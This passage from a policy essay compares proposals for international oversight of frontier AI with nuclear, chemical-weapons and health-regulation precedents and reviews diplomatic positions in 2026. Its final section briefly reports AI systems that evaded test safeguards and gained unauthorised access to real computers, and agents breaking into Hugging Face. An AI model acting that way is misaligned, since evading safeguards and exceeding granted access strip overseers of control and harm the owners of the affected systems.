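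Many developing countries fear that an AI treaty would keep the technology concentrated in other countries. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. In an interview by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, she recalls developing countries asking whether talk of safety was a way to deny them access, and whether they were about to get another nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A promise of technology would probably reassure these countries more than any limit on the agency's powers.

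### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Supporters of an AI agency often compare it to the IAEA. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, did so in September 2026, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's diplomatic academy, thinks such a body is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he argued that verifying a comprehensive ban is practically impossible because states may keep their most advanced work secret, the technology has both civilian and military uses, and it spreads quickly among a huge number of users and systems.

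Miotti argues that building advanced AI is a large industrial process that is visible by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. But he concedes that within a few years, better algorithms and chips may make the necessary hardware too small to monitor.

The two men mostly describe different stages. Miotti's evidence concerns training, while Kozyulin's doubts about spread apply best to finished models, which, unlike enriched uranium, are very easy to copy. An agency modelled on the IAEA would have little to inspect once a dangerous model had leaked.

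Miotti also points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. Non-proliferation explains only part of this, since the NPT did not take effect until 1970 and the nuclear powers also deterred one another. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer match for a ban on superintelligence. Under it, the United States offered to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The NPT later succeeded partly because it let five powers keep their nuclear weapons, whereas the MIRI draft would make the leaders in AI stop before they reached superintelligence, much as the Baruch Plan would have made the Soviet Union stop before it had a bomb.

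Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, draw on a wider set of precedents. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

Chemical weapons and diseases resemble AI in ways that uranium does not. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, and inspectors visit private plants that make them. A virus copies itself and crosses borders, as a stolen model might. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. A similar duty for serious AI incidents would go further than the US–China channel because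 it would bind every member state and set a deadline.

These systems have also failed at times. Syria hid chemical weapons after it joined the convention, and the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. The systems are still worth having, because fewer chemical weapons and earlier warnings of disease save lives even when some states cheat. Robinson and Üzümcü's precedents therefore support common tests, inspections and incident reports fairly well, but offer less support for a ban whose defenders believe a single violation could kill everyone.

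### Weaker terms with more members

On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal that is much less demanding than any of the blueprints. They and 20 other leaders, representing 20 states and the European Commission between them, want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

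Signing the leaders' call for oversight of frontier AI commits a government to nothing enforceable. The leaders did not create an agency or define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Nor did they ask anyone to slow down research. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico, reported that Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea only because of the UN. Støre hopes that the G7 and G20 will take it up, because these smaller groups are more focused.

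This flexibility helped them gather signatures from Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia, but the most important countries, including the United States, China, Britain and France, were not signatories at the launch. Of the five chip suppliers that Belfield's agreement would need, only the Netherlands signed. An institution formed by the signatories could compare tests and collect incident reports, but it would have few frontier developers to inspect and little control over chips.

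Guterres proposed another light option at a summit in Barbados on November 23. He asked states to develop a principles-based framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

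President Emmanuel Macron of France has proposed a stronger incentive. By November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had backed his Paris Call for AI Security. He told the Barbados summit that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles, according to dpa-AFX. This resembles the benefit of certification in the proposal by Trager and colleagues. But principles are easy to accept, so the condition would put little pressure on companies or governments until an outside body checked what they did.

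Others think a broad agreement would waste time. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected to the September appeal because a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already restrain the leading developers by enforcing existing laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, also wants countries to act separately. His September *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) called on every country to license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous work and ban rule-breaking companies from its market.

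National action is quicker than an international agreement, and a large market such as the EU can influence foreign companies. But national action cannot stop a company from training a model elsewhere and keeping it for internal use, which is why the blueprints need other countries to join. The two approaches are compatible, and a country that had already licensed its developers would find it much easier to join an agreement later.

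Weak agreements have sometimes led to strong ones. The Vienna Convention on ozone led to the Montreal Protocol within two years, but scientists had found the Antarctic ozone hole in between. Governments that start with shared AI tests would need a similar source of pressure to go further. The September appeal would at least give them an occasion to do so, because the institution would call states together when AI reaches certain capability thresholds, if states ever agree on those thresholds.

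Broad membership is also harder to achieve than it was two years ago. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI with more than 120 co-sponsors. In November 2026, one of its committees approved a Russian resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The Russian text covered access for developing countries and preventing monopolies, but not military AI. Western states may have opposed it as much because Russia sponsored it as because of its content, so the vote is poor evidence of how states would vote on frontier AI limits.

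Many governments want a say in the rules and access to AI in return for joining. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that a UN advisory body found 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven leading AI initiatives, and that China is using this gap to build support. In October, China published its "Xiong'an Vision", which advocates rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Open models give these countries access, but inspectors cannot take back a model once it has been released.

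### Positions after the incidents of 2026

The September appeal is the clearest case of governments acting on the year's events. Its signatories mention AI systems that evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computers, and cite warnings from scientists and executives about the pace of development. According to Anews, Støre said that such concerns from AI companies had prompted the initiative. The statement does not show that any of these leaders had previously opposed an international institution, so they may have already been sympathetic to the idea before publicly requesting one.

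Developing countries seem to have moved further. Dwan says governments that once saw AI safety as a possible barrier to access are now approaching a consensus that they need to discuss safety and risk management. She calls this very new. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the September appeal, which also asks governments not to widen the gap in access to AI.

American policy has changed less. Miotti attributes the June executive order on voluntary model reviews to the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The order came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, Trump accepted the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By November, Bessent said the need to manage new risks would grow as AI advanced.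 Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", though he said in Shenzhen that people had to watch it carefully.

The US government has become more willing to talk to China about AI risks, but it has not accepted any limit on its own developers. The change in tone between its June and November statements may be due as much to diplomacy as to the incidents, since Bessent was arguing for American competitiveness in the first and preparing for a summit in the second.

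China's call at the Security Council for limits on AI is not clear evidence of a change either, because Beijing has supported a UN role in governing AI since at least 2023 and has not named a limit it would accept on its own companies. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they agreed there to exchange confidential reports on their countries' largest AI systems, each government would for the first time have to reveal something it would rather keep secret.
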